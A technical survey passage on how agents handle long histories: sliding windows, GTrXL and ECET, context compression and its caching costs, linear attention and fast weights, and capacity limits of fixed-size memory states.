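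What fills the history depends on the task. *Agent-Omit* (2026) measured an agent based on Qwen3-8B, a small language model, in a simulated online shop. Tool results made up 52.2 percent of its tokens, reasoning 45.1 percent and actions only 2.7 percent. The reasoning came mostly in the first turns, while the tokens from tool results accumulated linearly over the turns. *Stable Geometry with Divergent Task Evidence for Efficient Long-Horizon Agent Compression* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured an average of 2.69 million tokens per task for an agent that kept its whole history, close to the total in the 50-turn example.

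### A window of recent steps

The simplest way to limit computation is to attend only to the last $w$ steps. With a cache in each layer, a decision then takes at most $w$ comparisons per head per layer, and memory use stays fixed, however long the episode.

In a T-maze with a 1,000-step corridor, an agent that receives only its last 100 observations has to guess the door, and training can't fix this. To give the agent enough observations, its designer would have to know in advance how far back the important one lies.

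Short windows do well in tasks where recent steps contain the answer. In *Efficient Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Shala, Biedenkapp and colleagues (2025) compared several meta-RL agents, including TrMRL, a transformer that uses only the last five steps. In one test, a simulated robot had to push an object to a goal whose position it had to discover. TrMRL succeeded in more than 80 percent of attempts on goals it had not met in training. When the researchers gave it 125 steps, its success rate stayed low over the training time they allowed. A longer window contains more information, but the agent also needs more experience to learn which parts of it matter.

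### Segments with a memory in every layer

The Gated Transformer-XL (GTrXL) by Parisotto and colleagues is the standard windowed transformer in reinforcement learning. It uses the memory mechanism of Transformer-XL, an earlier language model. The network processes the history in consecutive segments, and each layer stores its own inputs for the last $M$ steps. A new step attends to the stored steps and the earlier steps of its own segment, so each layer makes at most about $M$ plus the segment length comparisons for each new step.

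Their main network had 12 layers and a memory of 512 steps. Because the window applies inside each layer, information from up to 12 × 512 = 6,144 steps back can in principle reach a decision. Each decision still needs little more than 512 comparisons per head per layer.

In the 1,000-step maze, the signal's own entry disappears from the first layer's memory after 512 steps. The signal can reach the junction only through an intermediate step:

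1. A step between 489 and 513 attends to the signal in the first layer and includes it in its output.
2. That output enters the second layer's memory.
3. At step 1,001, the second layer attends to it and recovers the signal.

The architecture allows this relay, but training does little to encourage it. GTrXL treats its stored vectors as constants when it computes weight changes, so learning from a wrong choice at the junction changes how the network reads its memory but not what an earlier segment wrote there. Nothing that happens at step 500 depends on the signal, so training at that step doesn't reward passing it on. An agent might still learn the relay by accident or as a side effect of another task. This argument rests on the design alone, because DMLab-30 scores average over many kinds of task and cannot isolate the relay.

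GTrXL was a large improvement on the ordinary transformer, which often did no better than an agent that acts at random. Parisotto and colleagues moved layer normalization, a rescaling step, to the input of each sub-network and added learned gates that start out almost closed. The untrained network therefore passes the current observation to the output nearly unchanged, so the agent can learn to react to it before learning to use memory. After 10 billion steps, GTrXL clearly outperformed a three-layer LSTM on the DMLab-30 tasks that need memory and did slightly better on the rest. It later became the baseline for designs that need less computation, including the linear attention in AGaLiTe.

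### Attention within episodes and then across them

In meta-RL the history divides into episodes, and Shala and colleagues use this structure in their Efficient Cross-Episodic Transformer (ECET). The agent remembers the last $E$ episodes and takes a short sequence of $n$ steps from each. One transformer turns each sequence into a single vector, and a second attends to the $E$ vectors to produce a description of the task. A small network then chooses the action from this description and the current state.

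A flat transformer over the same steps would fill an attention matrix of $(En)^2$ entries. Shala and colleagues give the complexity of their design as $O(E^2 + n^2)$, but their published procedure fills $En^2 + E^2$ entries, because at every decision it draws a new sequence from each remembered episode and the first transformer has to process all $E$ of them. With their settings of 25 episodes and five steps, that is 1,250 entries per head and layer, against 15,625 for the flat transformer and 650 by the published formula. An agent could reach the published figure by drawing each finished episode's sequence only once and storing its vector. In either version, the number of entries doesn't depend on how long the episodes are.

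The drawback is that the agent ignores almost all of its history. It uses only the last five steps of the current episode, so in the 1,000-step maze it loses the signal almost at once. Sampling earlier episodes helps when the same door stays correct from one episode to the next, but only if a sample includes the reward at the end. If the procedure picks five consecutive steps at random, it includes that reward about once in a thousand episodes. Even with 24 finished episodes in memory, the agent would see which door is correct at only about 2 percent of its decisions.

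ECET nevertheless did best in most of its tests. On ML10, a set of robot-arm tasks, it succeeded in more than 80 percent of attempts at the ten training tasks, about 20 percentage points more than the other methods, and in about 35 percent at five new tasks. A version that processed the same sampled steps in one flat sequence learned more slowly. On new tasks, ECET's return was as high in the first episode as in later ones, when it had up to 25 episodes to draw on. Shala and colleagues regard this as a strength, but it also suggests that using earlier episodes helps little on their tasks, which makes the results weaker evidence about memory. A maze with a distant signal would be a harder test of memory.

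### Summaries and compressed context

Language-model agents more often shorten the text itself. An agent can drop its oldest messages (truncation), replace old tool results with a short placeholder, or replace the history with a summary written by a model. It usually does this when the context passes a threshold. If the context never exceeds $W$ tokens, each new token attends to at most $W$ others, and the total input over $T$ turns is at most $WT$, which grows linearly with $T$. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) illustrates the saving with turns of 500 tokens and a limit of 4,000. An agent that sends its full history reads about 6 times as many tokens as the limited agent over 100 turns, and 13 times as many over 200.

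This kind of shortening is already routine. *Beyond Token Savings* (Satish, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) cites a record of 13 million sessions with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Sessions that needed shortening accounted for 44.2 percent of all tokens, and the median shortening removed 72.8 percent of the context.

Satish and colleagues tested 65 ways of shortening the history on three open-weight models, in nearly 35,000 runs. With one of the models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, every method reduced the number of tokens, but the effects on cost, success rate and running time varied widely. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix real faults in software projects, clearing old tool results cut tokens by 43% and the bill by 29% compared with keeping the full history, with about the same success rate. Replacing the history with a summary used almost the same number of tokens but lowered the success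 rate by 11 percentage points. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line tasks, 11 of 12 methods lowered the success rate by 5 to 13 points. All 12 took longer than keeping the full history, even though most used less than half the tokens.

The bill falls more slowly than the token count because any edit to the history invalidates the cache from that point on. Suppose the agent in the 50-turn example kept its prompt and only the last 20,000 tokens of its history, dropping the oldest 2,000 at every turn. The text after the prompt would start at a different place each time, so the provider would charge for all 20,000 tokens at the full price of $8 per million, or $0.16 per turn. Sending the full history at turn 50 costs only $0.04, because all but the newest 2,000 tokens are cached. At these prices, the shortened history is cheaper only once the full history exceeds about 700,000 tokens.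 The same effect probably explains why clearing tool results after every step cut the bill by only 5 percent in Satish and colleagues' test, compared with keeping the full history. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* found that applications that rebuild their context at each turn reuse 1 percent or less of it.

Rare, large cuts avoid most of this, but the summary itself costs money. If the agent replaces 98,000 tokens of history with a 10,000-token summary at turn 50, it pays about $0.52 to read the history, write the summary and store it. Most of that is for the writing, because Claude Fable 5.2's output costs $40 per million tokens. Each later turn saves 88,000 cached tokens, worth less than two cents, so the summary pays for itself after about 30 turns. Without the cache discount, it would take two turns.

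Kumar derived a similar condition for having a cheaper model shorten a tool result before it enters the history. If the summary is very short, this pays off when the number of remaining turns exceeds

$$\frac{\text{cheap model's price per input token}}{\text{main model's price per cached token}}.$$

With Claude Haiku 4.5 at $1 per million input tokens and Claude Fable 5.2 as the main model, the threshold is five turns, regardless of the size of the tool result. In Kumar's simulations, this kind of delegation raised the total cost in half of the settings.

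Besides saving money, shortening a history keeps the context within the model's limit and leaves less irrelevant text to search through. Whether the agent loses something it needs depends on the method. If the signal in the T-maze arrives as a tool result, truncation deletes it first because it is the oldest. Clearing tool results deletes it too, unless the agent repeated the signal in one of its own messages. A summary can keep the signal in a few words if the model writing it identifies the signal as important.

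Wang and colleagues show that a plausible rule for shortening a history can easily discard the wrong steps. They compared two rules that kept the same number of steps. The first chose steps that together covered the range of topics in the history, judged by the vectors a language model assigns to them. The second gave priority to goals, recent errors and changes to files. By a standard measure of overall similarity, the two selections represented the history equally well, but the first kept only 31 percent of the steps most similar to the agent's next action, while the second kept 69 percent. An agent that used the second rule read 2.11 million tokens per task instead of 2.69 million and did about as well.

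An agent can shrink old steps instead of deleting them. In *Resolution as Attention for Efficient Agent Memory Perception*, Xiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) turn each past step into an image of its text and use smaller images for steps that a small model judges less relevant. Halving an image's width and height cuts its tokens to about a quarter. The agent keeps the originals, so a step that becomes relevant again can return at full size. This method reduced the tokens spent on history by up to 57.5 percent with comparable results. The per-step cost still grows linearly, because every step stays in the context at some size, and an agent that resizes old images at each turn also loses much of the benefit of the cache. In the maze, the agent would still have the signal at the junction if the small model rated it relevant enough to show at a legible size.

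A summary of limited length has to absorb new material repeatedly. Li, Yeh and Li (2026), in *Multi-Head Recurrent Memory Agents*, studied MemAgent, which reads a long document in pieces and rewrites a 4,096-token memory after each one. They distinguished failures where the answer to a question never entered the memory from failures where it entered and was later lost. The share of answers that entered the memory was stable for documents of 7,000 to 896,000 tokens, but the share of those that survived to the end fell below 30 percent for the longest documents.

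Each rewrite is another chance to lose a fact. If a fact has a 99 percent chance of surviving one rewrite, it has a 37 percent chance of surviving a hundred. MemAgent received the question with every piece of the document, so it could tell what was worth keeping. Most agents lack that advantage. An agent in a maze, for example, may have to store the signal before it can tell that the signal matters.

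Li and colleagues divided the memory into four blocks of 1,024 tokens and had the model rewrite only the block that had gone longest without a change, so each fact goes through a quarter as many rewrites. At 896,000 tokens, the survival rate rose to 74 percent and the share of correct answers rose from 22 to 50 percent, with the same total memory and no further training.

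## Linear attention: replacing the history with a fixed-size state

Linear attention also fits the history into a fixed amount of memory, but it keeps a running sum instead of a text summary. The network adds each new step to the sum with the same short formula and never rewrites what is already there. Katharopoulos and colleagues derived the formula from ordinary attention by replacing only the similarity score.

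### From a similarity score to a running sum

In terms of that score, the softmax weight of step $i$ at step $t$ is

$$\alpha_{t,i} = \frac{\kappa(q_t, k_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{t} \kappa(q_t, k_j)}, \qquad \kappa(q, k) = \exp\!\left(\frac{q \cdot k}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right).$$

Mathematicians call a similarity score such as $\kappa$ a kernel. Another kernel can replace the exponential as long as its scores are never negative.

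Katharopoulos and colleagues chose a kernel that splits into two factors, one for the query and one for the key:

$$\kappa(q, k) = \phi(q)^\top \phi(k).$$

The feature map $\phi$ turns a vector with $d_h$ entries into one with $d_k$ entries. With this kernel, the attention output is

$$y_t = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{t} v_i \, \phi(k_i)^\top \phi(q_t)}{\sum_{i=1}^{t} \phi(k_i)^\top \phi(q_t)} = \frac{\left(\sum_{i=1}^{t} v_i \, \phi(k_i)^\top\right) \phi(q_t)}{\left(\sum_{i=1}^{t} \phi(k_i)\right)^{\!\top} \phi(q_t)}.$$

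The second form follows because $\phi(q_t)$ is the same in every term and can move outside the sums. The sums then depend only on the history. Each $v_i \, \phi(k_i)^\top$ is an outer product, a table of $d_h$ rows and $d_k$ columns that holds every entry of $v_i$ multiplied by every entry of $\phi(k_i)$.

From here on, let $k_t$ and $q_t$ stand for the vectors after the feature map, so that $k_t = \phi(W_K x_t)$ and $q_t = \phi(W_Q x_t)$. The two sums then grow by one term per step:

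$$C_t = C_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad s_t = s_{t-1} + k_t, \qquad y_t = \frac{C_t \, q_t}{s_t^\top q_t}.$$

The recurrent state consists of the matrix $C_t$ and the vector $s_t$, which both start at zero. Once the agent has updated them, it can discard the step's key and value.

The running sums give exactly the same output as comparing the query with every stored key under the same kernel. Linear attention with a simple feature map is therefore an exact computation of a different kind of attention, although papers often group it with "fast approximations" of softmax attention. The same method fails for softmax because the feature map of the exponential has infinitely many entries. For single numbers, $e^{qk} = 1 + qk + \tfrac{1}{2}(qk)^2 + \ldots$, and each term adds an entry to $\phi$.

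### An example by hand

Suppose three steps have keys (1,0), (0,1) and (1,0) after the feature map, and values 3, 9 and 7. Since each value is a single number, $C$ has only one row.

| Step | Key | Value | $C$ after the step | $s$ after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1,0) | 3 | (3,0) | (1,0) |
| 2 | (0,1) | 9 | (3,9) | (1,1) |
| 3 | (1,0) | 7 | (10,9) | (2,1) |

For the query (1,0), the numerator is 10 and the denominator is 2, so the output is 5, the average of the two values whose keys match the query. The query (0,1) returns 9. No query can recover the 3 or the 7 alone, because the state contains only their sum.

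Softmax attention on the same vectors, without the scaling by $\sqrt{d_h}$, gives scores of 1, 0 and 1 and an output of $(10e + 9)/(2e + 1) \approx 5.62$. The second step has a score of zero but still gets a weight of about 0.16, which pulls the output towards 9. A longer query reduces that weight, and for (10,0) the output is 5.00 to two decimals. In linear attention, the length of $q_t$ cancels between numerator and denominator, so a longer query does not change the output.

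Each column of the state, divided by the matching entry of $s_t$, is a weighted average of all the values so far. Here the two averages are 10/2 = 5 and 9/1 = 9. The query affects only how these averages are mixed. If the feature map returned 1 for every input, the state would have a single column and the output would be the plain average of the values. SplAgger (Beck et al.) includes this plain average among the simple memories it compares. The sums do not depend on the order of the steps unless the inputs encode their positions.

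### Choosing the feature map

Katharopoulos and colleagues used the exponential linear unit plus one, or ELU+1, which applies

$$\phi(x) = \begin{cases} x + 1 & \text{if } x > 0 \\ e^{x} & \text{if } x \le 0 \end{cases}$$

to each entry separately, so $d_k = d_h$. Every output is positive, which keeps the scores positive. They preferred it to the simpler function that sets negative numbers to zero, because that function has a gradient of zero there and the network could not learn from those entries.

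ELU+1 never returns an exact zero, so keys overlap unless the network learns to separate them. If the vectors in the example were inputs to ELU+1 rather than outputs, (1,0) would become (2,1) and (0,1) would become (1,2). The output would be 86/14, or about 6.14, close to the plain average of 6.33. The network can separate the keys better by producing large negative inputs. For instance, (0,−5) becomes about (1, 0.007), which is nearly the key (1,0) in the example.

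In a 100-step corridor of the T-maze, suppose that the signal's key has a 1 in one column and each corridor step's key has $e^{-5}$ there. A query that reads only this column gives the signal a weight of $1/(1 + 100e^{-5})$, or about 0.60, the same weight softmax attention gave it when its score was 5 and all others were 0. Linear attention can pick out one step among a hundred, but only if the corridor keys, which are computed while the agent is still walking, have values near zero in that column. With softmax, much of the separation between the signal and the corridor steps can come from the query computed at the junction.

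Other feature maps give a sharper match but need a larger state. A kernel that squares the dot product has an exact feature map with $d_h^2$ entries. The Performer (Choromanski and colleagues) uses random projections to approximate the exponential, and the approximation improves as $d_k$ grows. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) compared these maps on English-to-German translation, using BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations. Softmax attention scored 27.7 on the test set and ELU+1 scored 26.8. The Performer scored 24.4 with 64 features and 27.7 with 512, but 512 features per head make the state eight times as large as 64 do. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, nevertheless judge that such approximations do not perform well in practice.

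### When the state is smaller than the cache

The computation and memory needed for a step no longer depend on $t$. For one head with $d_h = d_k = 64$, the state has 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers in $C_t$ and 64 in $s_t$, a total of 4,160. A key-value cache holds 128 numbers for each step, so it has 128$t$ after $t$ steps. The cache is smaller than the state only for the first 32 steps.

The break-even point for arithmetic comes later. Writing the outer product takes 4,096 multiplications, reading the state takes another 4,096, and the denominator and final division add 128. The total is 8,320 per decision, compared with 128$t$ for a cached softmax head, so the two are equal at step 65. In general, the state saves memory after about $d_k/2$ steps and computation after about $d_k$ steps. With 512 features per head, the break-even points are about 260 and 516 steps.

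The saving is also smaller for the network as a whole. In a layer of width 256 with eight heads, such as Katharopoulos and colleagues used, linear attention needs about 17,000 multiplications per decision, and the projections and the small network that follows need another 786,000. The whole layer therefore does about a fifth less arithmetic than a cached softmax layer at step 400, the length of SplAgger's T-maze, and four fifths less at step 6,400. The state of eight such layers takes up 0.27 megabytes at four bytes per number, about 4 percent of the cache's size at step 400 and a quarter of a percent at step 6,400.

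Beck and colleagues say that linear attention is faster than full attention but still needs significantly more computation than a recurrent network. Both take O(1) per step, so the difference comes from these constants. Their recurrent baseline is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM. A GRU with 256 memory entries and inputs of the same size stores 256 numbers and takes about 393,000 multiplications per step. One linear-attention layer of that width stores 8,448 numbers and takes about twice as many multiplications. Eight such layers store 264 times as many numbers as the GRU and take about 16 times as many multiplications.

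However, their conclusion does not follow from this. Beck and colleagues then restrict their comparison to methods with constant memory and computation per step, and linear attention meets that condition. Its disadvantage is a constant factor that depends on the numbers of layers, heads and features, and a designer can reduce it. Pramanik and colleagues do so by replacing each head's matrix with a small set of vectors. They point out that a network the size of GTrXL has 96 heads, each of which would need its own matrix.

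### Training on a whole episode

An agent acts using the running sums, but a training program with a finished episode can compute the same outputs in two ways. It can fill in the $T \times T$ table of scores and apply the causal mask, as in softmax attention, using O($T^2 d_k$) computation per head. Or it can build up the sums, using O($T d_h d_k$). *Transformers are SSMs* (Dao and Gu, 2024) describes these as two algorithms for the same function.

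In a simple implementation, the backward pass requires storing every intermediate $C_t$, one matrix for each step of the episode. Katharopoulos and colleagues avoided this by writing the gradients as running sums too. One pass from the first step to the last gives the gradients for the queries, and another from last to first gives those for the keys and values.

A program with fewer operations can still be slower. Buckman and Gelada (2024), in *Linear Transformers Are Faster After All*, timed several versions of linear attention in a GPT-2 language model on one GPU. The version that filled in the whole table was the fastest for most lengths, because GPUs are good at multiplying large matrices. A parallel version of the running sums overtook it only at about 100,000 tokens. The fastest program combined the two methods, storing the state once per chunk of the sequence and using the table of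 scores within each chunk. More recent programs gain an advantage at shorter lengths. Dao and Gu's overtook an optimized softmax program at about 2,000 tokens, and *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) reports that linear attention begins to gain at about 8,000.

These crossovers apply to training. While generating text, Buckman and Gelada's linear model took the same time for every token, however long the text.

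### The state as a set of weights

The state $C_t$ is a matrix that multiplies a vector to produce an output, as a layer of weights does in an ordinary neural network. Schlag and colleagues used this fact to connect linear attention to fast weight programmers, an idea that Jürgen Schmidhuber, a co-author, had published in the early 1990s. In a fast weight programmer, one network learns to change the weights of another. The first network's weights are called slow because they stay fixed after training. It changes the second network's weights with every input, so those are called fast.

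In linear attention, the matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are the slow weights and $C_t$ holds the fast ones. At each step the slow network produces a key and a value, and their outer product is the change to the fast weights. The model reads from memory by passing a query through the fast network. Without the denominator $s_t^\top q_t$, the equations match Schmidhuber's apart from small differences, such as how the network forms the query. Many later designs drop the denominator, partly because the entries of $s_t$ can only grow.

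Both kinds of learning in meta-RL are then changes to weights. A training algorithm adjusts the slow weights over many tasks, and the agent learns within one task by adjusting its fast weights. Irie and Gershman describe a construction by von Oswald and colleagues in which the fast weights carry out a step of gradient descent, the standard method for training a network.

Suppose an agent has to learn that the reward is twice a number $z$, and it has observed rewards of 2 for $z = 1$ and 4 for $z = 2$. One step of gradient descent on the squared error, starting from a weight of zero with a learning rate of 0.2, gives a weight of 0.2 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 2. Linear attention computes the same weight if the keys are the observed $z$, the values are 0.2 times the rewards, the feature map leaves its input unchanged and there is no denominator. A query of 3 then returns 6. This construction proves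 that suitable slow weights exist for problems of this kind, but not that training finds them.

The fast-weight view also clarifies what the softmax contributes. If a transformer drops the softmax and compares queries and keys by their dot product alone, a fixed-size matrix can compute everything the transformer computes with a growing cache. Irie and Gershman conclude that the softmax makes the growing cache worth keeping, since it can pick out one entry sharply among many.

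Schlag and colleagues show that the fixed-size matrix can store at most $d_k$ associations without interference between them.

### Two neighbouring methods

State-space models are another family of networks with a fixed-size state, and Lu and colleagues used one for meta-RL. Their basic form is

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t,$$

followed by a linear readout of $h_t$. In the early versions, $A$ and $B$ are the same at every step. The model then treats every input alike, and Dao and Gu find no direct link to attention. Selective versions, such as the Mamba models, compute $A_t$ and $B_t$ from the current input.

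The two families overlap when $A_t$ only multiplies the whole state by one number $a_t$ between 0 and 1. Dao and Gu (2024) prove that such a model, which they call Mamba-2, equals attention without a softmax in which the score of step $i$ at step $t$ is multiplied by $a_{i+1} a_{i+2} \cdots a_t$. If every $a_t$ is 1, the result is linear attention without its denominator. If every $a_t$ is 0.99, a signal from 100 steps back has 37 percent of its original strength. Linear attention is therefore the case without decay, and researchers who improved it mostly did so by adding some form of decay.

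Sparse attention instead keeps the softmax and the separate steps, and saves computation by comparing each query with only some of the keys. The simplest case is a sliding window. Sparse Transformers, by Child and colleagues, use a fixed pattern that reduces the comparisons for a sequence of $T$ steps to O($T\sqrt{T}$). The Reformer, by Kitaev and colleagues, uses hashing to group similar keys and needs O($T \log T$). The saving can be large. At 6,400 steps, $T\sqrt{T}$ is 80 times smaller than the $T^2$ of full attention.

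A sparse method has to store every key and value in case a later query selects it, unless its pattern permanently rules out old steps, so its memory still grows with $t$. Katharopoulos and colleagues also note that these two methods do not speed up step-by-step generation. Linear attention, by contrast, lets every past step influence the output but stores none of them individually.

### The first results

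"Transformers are RNNs" (2020), which introduced linear attention in this form, reported that it was "up to 4000x faster" than a softmax transformer and performed about as well. The speedup was measured on CIFAR-10 image generation, compared with a softmax model that recomputed its whole history for every value. The table gives the main results, including those for a softmax model with a cache.

| Test | Softmax, no cache | Softmax, cached | Linear attention |
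|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, images per second | 0.45 | 7.56 | 142.8 |
| CIFAR-10, images per second | 0.004 | 0.32 | 17.85 |
| MNIST, bits per value (lower is better) | 0.621 | 0.621 | 0.644 |
| CIFAR-10, bits per value (lower is better) | 3.47 | 3.47 | 3.40 |
| Speech recognition, error rate | 5.12% | not tested | 8.08% |

The speedup on CIFAR-10 falls from about 4,460 times to 56 times when the baseline is the cached softmax model. The 56-fold speedup depends on generating many images at once, which the small state makes possible. Linear attention took 61 seconds to generate a single image on a GPU, only 9 seconds less than the cached softmax model. An agent acting in one environment is closer to the single-image case.

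The results on learning were also mixed. On a task of copying sequences of up to 128 symbols, linear attention reached the same final error as softmax attention. It scored better on CIFAR-10, where every model trained for one week on one GPU, because it got through three times as much training data in that time. On speech recognition, where every model trained until it stopped improving, linear attention was three times faster per pass through the data but made over 50% more errors than softmax attention.

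Later tests on text found a clearer gap between softmax and linear attention. On a collection of Wikipedia articles, Schlag and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better. Their smaller softmax model scored 34.1 and the linear one 38.3. Buckman and Gelada trained both kinds of GPT-2 for 24 hours on short web articles, and the gap widened with longer contexts. Softmax models with contexts of 1,024 tokens or more all ended at a similar error, while the linear models became less stable and ended with a higher error as the context grew. The articles averaged only about 500 tokens, so the extra context contained almost nothing useful, and the linear models seemed unable to filter it out.

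Developers of large language models now mostly combine improved versions of linear attention with other layers. According to *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention*, recent frontier models add either a few softmax layers or sliding-window layers. Only the sliding-window design keeps memory constant, because each full softmax layer needs a cache that grows with the history. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) examined the design with softmax layers and found that the linear layers help build the query, which the softmax layers use to look up the stored item.

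## What a fixed-size state cannot keep

Suppose an agent with linear attention queries its state $C_t$ with the key $k_j$ of an item it stored earlier. Without the denominator, it reads

$$C_t k_j = (k_j \cdot k_j)\, v_j + \sum_{i \neq j} (k_i \cdot k_j)\, v_i .$$

The first term is the stored value times a scale factor, and the second is interference from the rest of the history. The interference is zero for all possible values only if $k_j$ is orthogonal to every other key. A space of $d_k$ dimensions holds at most $d_k$ mutually orthogonal vectors, which is why Schlag and colleagues give a limit of $d_k$ items for one head.

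### Three items in two dimensions

In this example, $d_k = 2$ and the agent stores the values 3, 9 and 7 under the keys (1,0), (0,1) and (0.6,0.8), which all have length 1. After two steps, the query (1,0) returns exactly 3 and (0,1) returns exactly 9. The third key has to overlap with at least one of the others, because a two-dimensional space has only two mutually orthogonal directions. The table gives the weights when the agent queries with the third key. The softmax version multiplies each score by 20 before the exponential.

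| Key | Value | Score | Weight in linear attention | Weight in softmax attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | 3 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.0003 |
| (0,1) | 9 | 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.018 |
| (0.6,0.8) | 7 | 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.98 |

Linear attention returns 6.67 and softmax attention 7.03. The linear answer looks close only because the other two values happen to lie on either side of 7. If the third value were 50, linear attention would return 24.6 and softmax attention 49.2.

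Adding the third item also makes retrieval of the first two inaccurate. The query (1,0), which returned 3, now returns 4.5. No other way of reading the state can recover the original values, because the values 7.2, 14.6 and 0 under the same three keys would produce the same state. Softmax attention can distinguish these two histories because its cache holds each value separately.

### How many items fit

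Schlag and colleagues tested the limit by training small models on lists of key-value pairs that each ended with one of the keys as a query. The keys had 64 entries, and the lists grew from 20 pairs to 600. Linear attention with the ELU+1 feature map began to make errors at about 60 pairs. Feature maps with 128, 256 and 384 features began to make errors near 128, 256 and 384 pairs, respectively. Softmax attention did best throughout, although it had trouble converging fully above 500 pairs.

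Those models could learn keys that stayed out of each other's way. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometry-Based Capacity Theory for Finite-Feature Associative Memory*, analysed the less favourable case in which random features turn given vectors into keys. They measured recall by the cosine of the angle between the retrieved value and the stored one, which is 1 for perfect recall. For $N$ stored items,

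$$\text{cosine} \approx \left(1 + \frac{N-1}{d_k} + \sum_{i \neq j} K_{ij}^2\right)^{-1/2},$$

where $K_{ij}$ is the similarity of items $i$ and $j$ under the kernel that the features approximate. The formula assumes independent random values and a query identical to a stored key.

If the items are all dissimilar, storing 64 items in 64 features gives a cosine of 0.71, and reaching 0.95 takes about nine features per item. Adding features shrinks the fraction in the formula but doesn't change the sum. If 100 items each have a similarity of 0.3 to all the others, the cosine cannot exceed 0.32 no matter how many features the state has. An agent's observations often look alike, as in a uniform corridor, and a wider state then helps little unless the network learns keys that separate the steps worth remembering.

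A looser standard of recall allows more items. Often a network only has to pick the right answer from a known list, so the retrieved value can be noisy as long as the correct item scores highest. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, proved that a $d \times d$ matrix can do this for $n$ random pairs as long as $n \ln n$ stays below about $d^2/2$, and that no matrix can do it beyond that point. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) independently reached the same threshold for a simplified version of the problem.

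For $d = 64$ the threshold is roughly 350 pairs, though the formula becomes exact only as $d$ grows. Reaching it requires computing the matrix from all the pairs at once. An agent can update the plain sum of outer products step by step, but this sum needs $d^2$ to exceed $8n \ln n$, which allows only about 110 pairs.

Ghriss and Chakraborty (2026), in *Kernelized Linear Attention*, put linear and softmax attention on one scale. They count an item as retrievable if it contributes more power to the output than all the other items together. With random values and keys of width $p$ spread out as evenly as possible, linear attention can retrieve from fewer than $2p$ items. Softmax attention can retrieve from up to about

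$$1 + \exp\!\left(2\beta\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{p}}\right)\right)$$

items, where $\beta$ is the factor that multiplies the scores. For $p = 64$, this means 127 items with linear attention, about 6,300 with softmax attention at $\beta = 5$, and more than $10^{15}$ at $\beta = 20$. Even softmax attention cannot separate two items with identical keys.

Ghriss and Chakraborty also trained models on lists of up to 64 pairs and tested them on longer ones, with many queries per list. The table shows the share of correct answers. Gated linear attention and the two DeltaNets are improved forms of linear attention that can forget or correct what they stored. KATA-M1, one of Ghriss and Chakraborty's own designs, uses the squared dot product as its score.

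| Model | Numbers stored | 128 pairs | 256 pairs | 512 pairs | 1,024 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, no position encoding | 1,048,576 at the longest length | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Gated linear attention | 8,192 | 0.900 | 0.496 | 0.151 | 0.038 |
| DeltaNet | 8,192 | 0.992 | 0.733 | 0.249 | 0.047 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 8,192 | 1.000 | 0.944 | 0.515 | 0.170 |
| Gated linear attention, wider heads | 65,536 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.902 | 0.491 |
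| KATA-M1 | 266,240 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.985 |

Recall generally rises with the size of the state. In simpler versions, whose feature maps only keep entries non-negative, as ELU+1 does, recall collapsed soon after the number of pairs passed the width of a head. Part of the decline may come from testing the models on longer lists than they were trained on. The recall of a softmax model with rotary position encoding, a common way of marking the order of steps, fell to 0.012 at 1,024 pairs, even though its cache held every pair.

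### A state that only adds

Plain linear attention has no operation that removes an item. In *Variational Linear Attention*, Pandey and Singh (2026) fed random inputs to several models and measured the size of the state as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For plain linear attention, it grew by about 1.6 per step and reached 1,630 after 1,000 steps. With their own method, which writes only the difference between the new value and what the memory already returns, it stayed below 15. Their recall test is weaker evidence, because its softmax baseline answered only 26 percent of queries correctly with four pairs, a task that softmax attention should solve easily.

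Growth alone need not distort the output, because the denominator grows too, but each item's share of the total keeps shrinking. If the keys of $T$ other steps each overlap with the wanted key by $\varepsilon$, the wanted item gets a weight of $1/(1 + T\varepsilon)$, and keeping half the weight requires $\varepsilon \le 1/T$. The overlap therefore has to be 64 times smaller over 6,400 steps than over 100. With softmax attention, the wanted item keeps half the weight if its score exceeds the others by $\ln T$, which is 4.6 for 100 steps and 8.8 for 6,400.

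Schlag and colleagues observed the breakdown on Wikipedia text. A linear model that started each 384-word segment with an empty state had a perplexity of 33.0. When the model carried its state over between segments, perplexity rose above 260, or above 1,600 without the denominator. An agent in a long meta-episode carries its state over in the same way.

Outdated items cause problems even in a short history. If the correct door in a maze changes between episodes, a sum contains both the old door and the new one under the same key. Schlag and colleagues tested this with 40 pairs drawn from 20 keys, so later values often replaced earlier ones. The sum failed even though the state had room for all 20 keys.

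Softmax attention also needs position information to identify a key's latest value. In a test by Ghriss and Chakraborty, each key appeared twice with different values, and the model had to return the later one. A softmax model without position encoding scored about 0.5, because the two entries matched the query equally well. With rotary position encoding, it scored 0.998 for 64 keys but only 0.160 for 384.

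### Bounds for any fixed memory

Better feature maps and update rules raise a state's capacity, but some limits apply to every model with a fixed memory. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener et al., 2024) proves one for copying. The model reads a random string of $L$ symbols from an alphabet of $D$ and then has to reproduce it. Its output depends only on its state at the end of the string, so a model with $|\mathcal{S}|$ possible states can produce at most $|\mathcal{S}|$ different copies. There are $D^L$ possible strings, so the chance of success is at most $|\mathcal{S}|/D^L$. A model whose state has fewer than $L \log_2 D - 1$ bits therefore fails more than half the time.

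The proof holds for any number of weights and any amount of computing time, but it assumes uniformly random strings. A model can compress ordinary text, so it can copy more of it than of random text.

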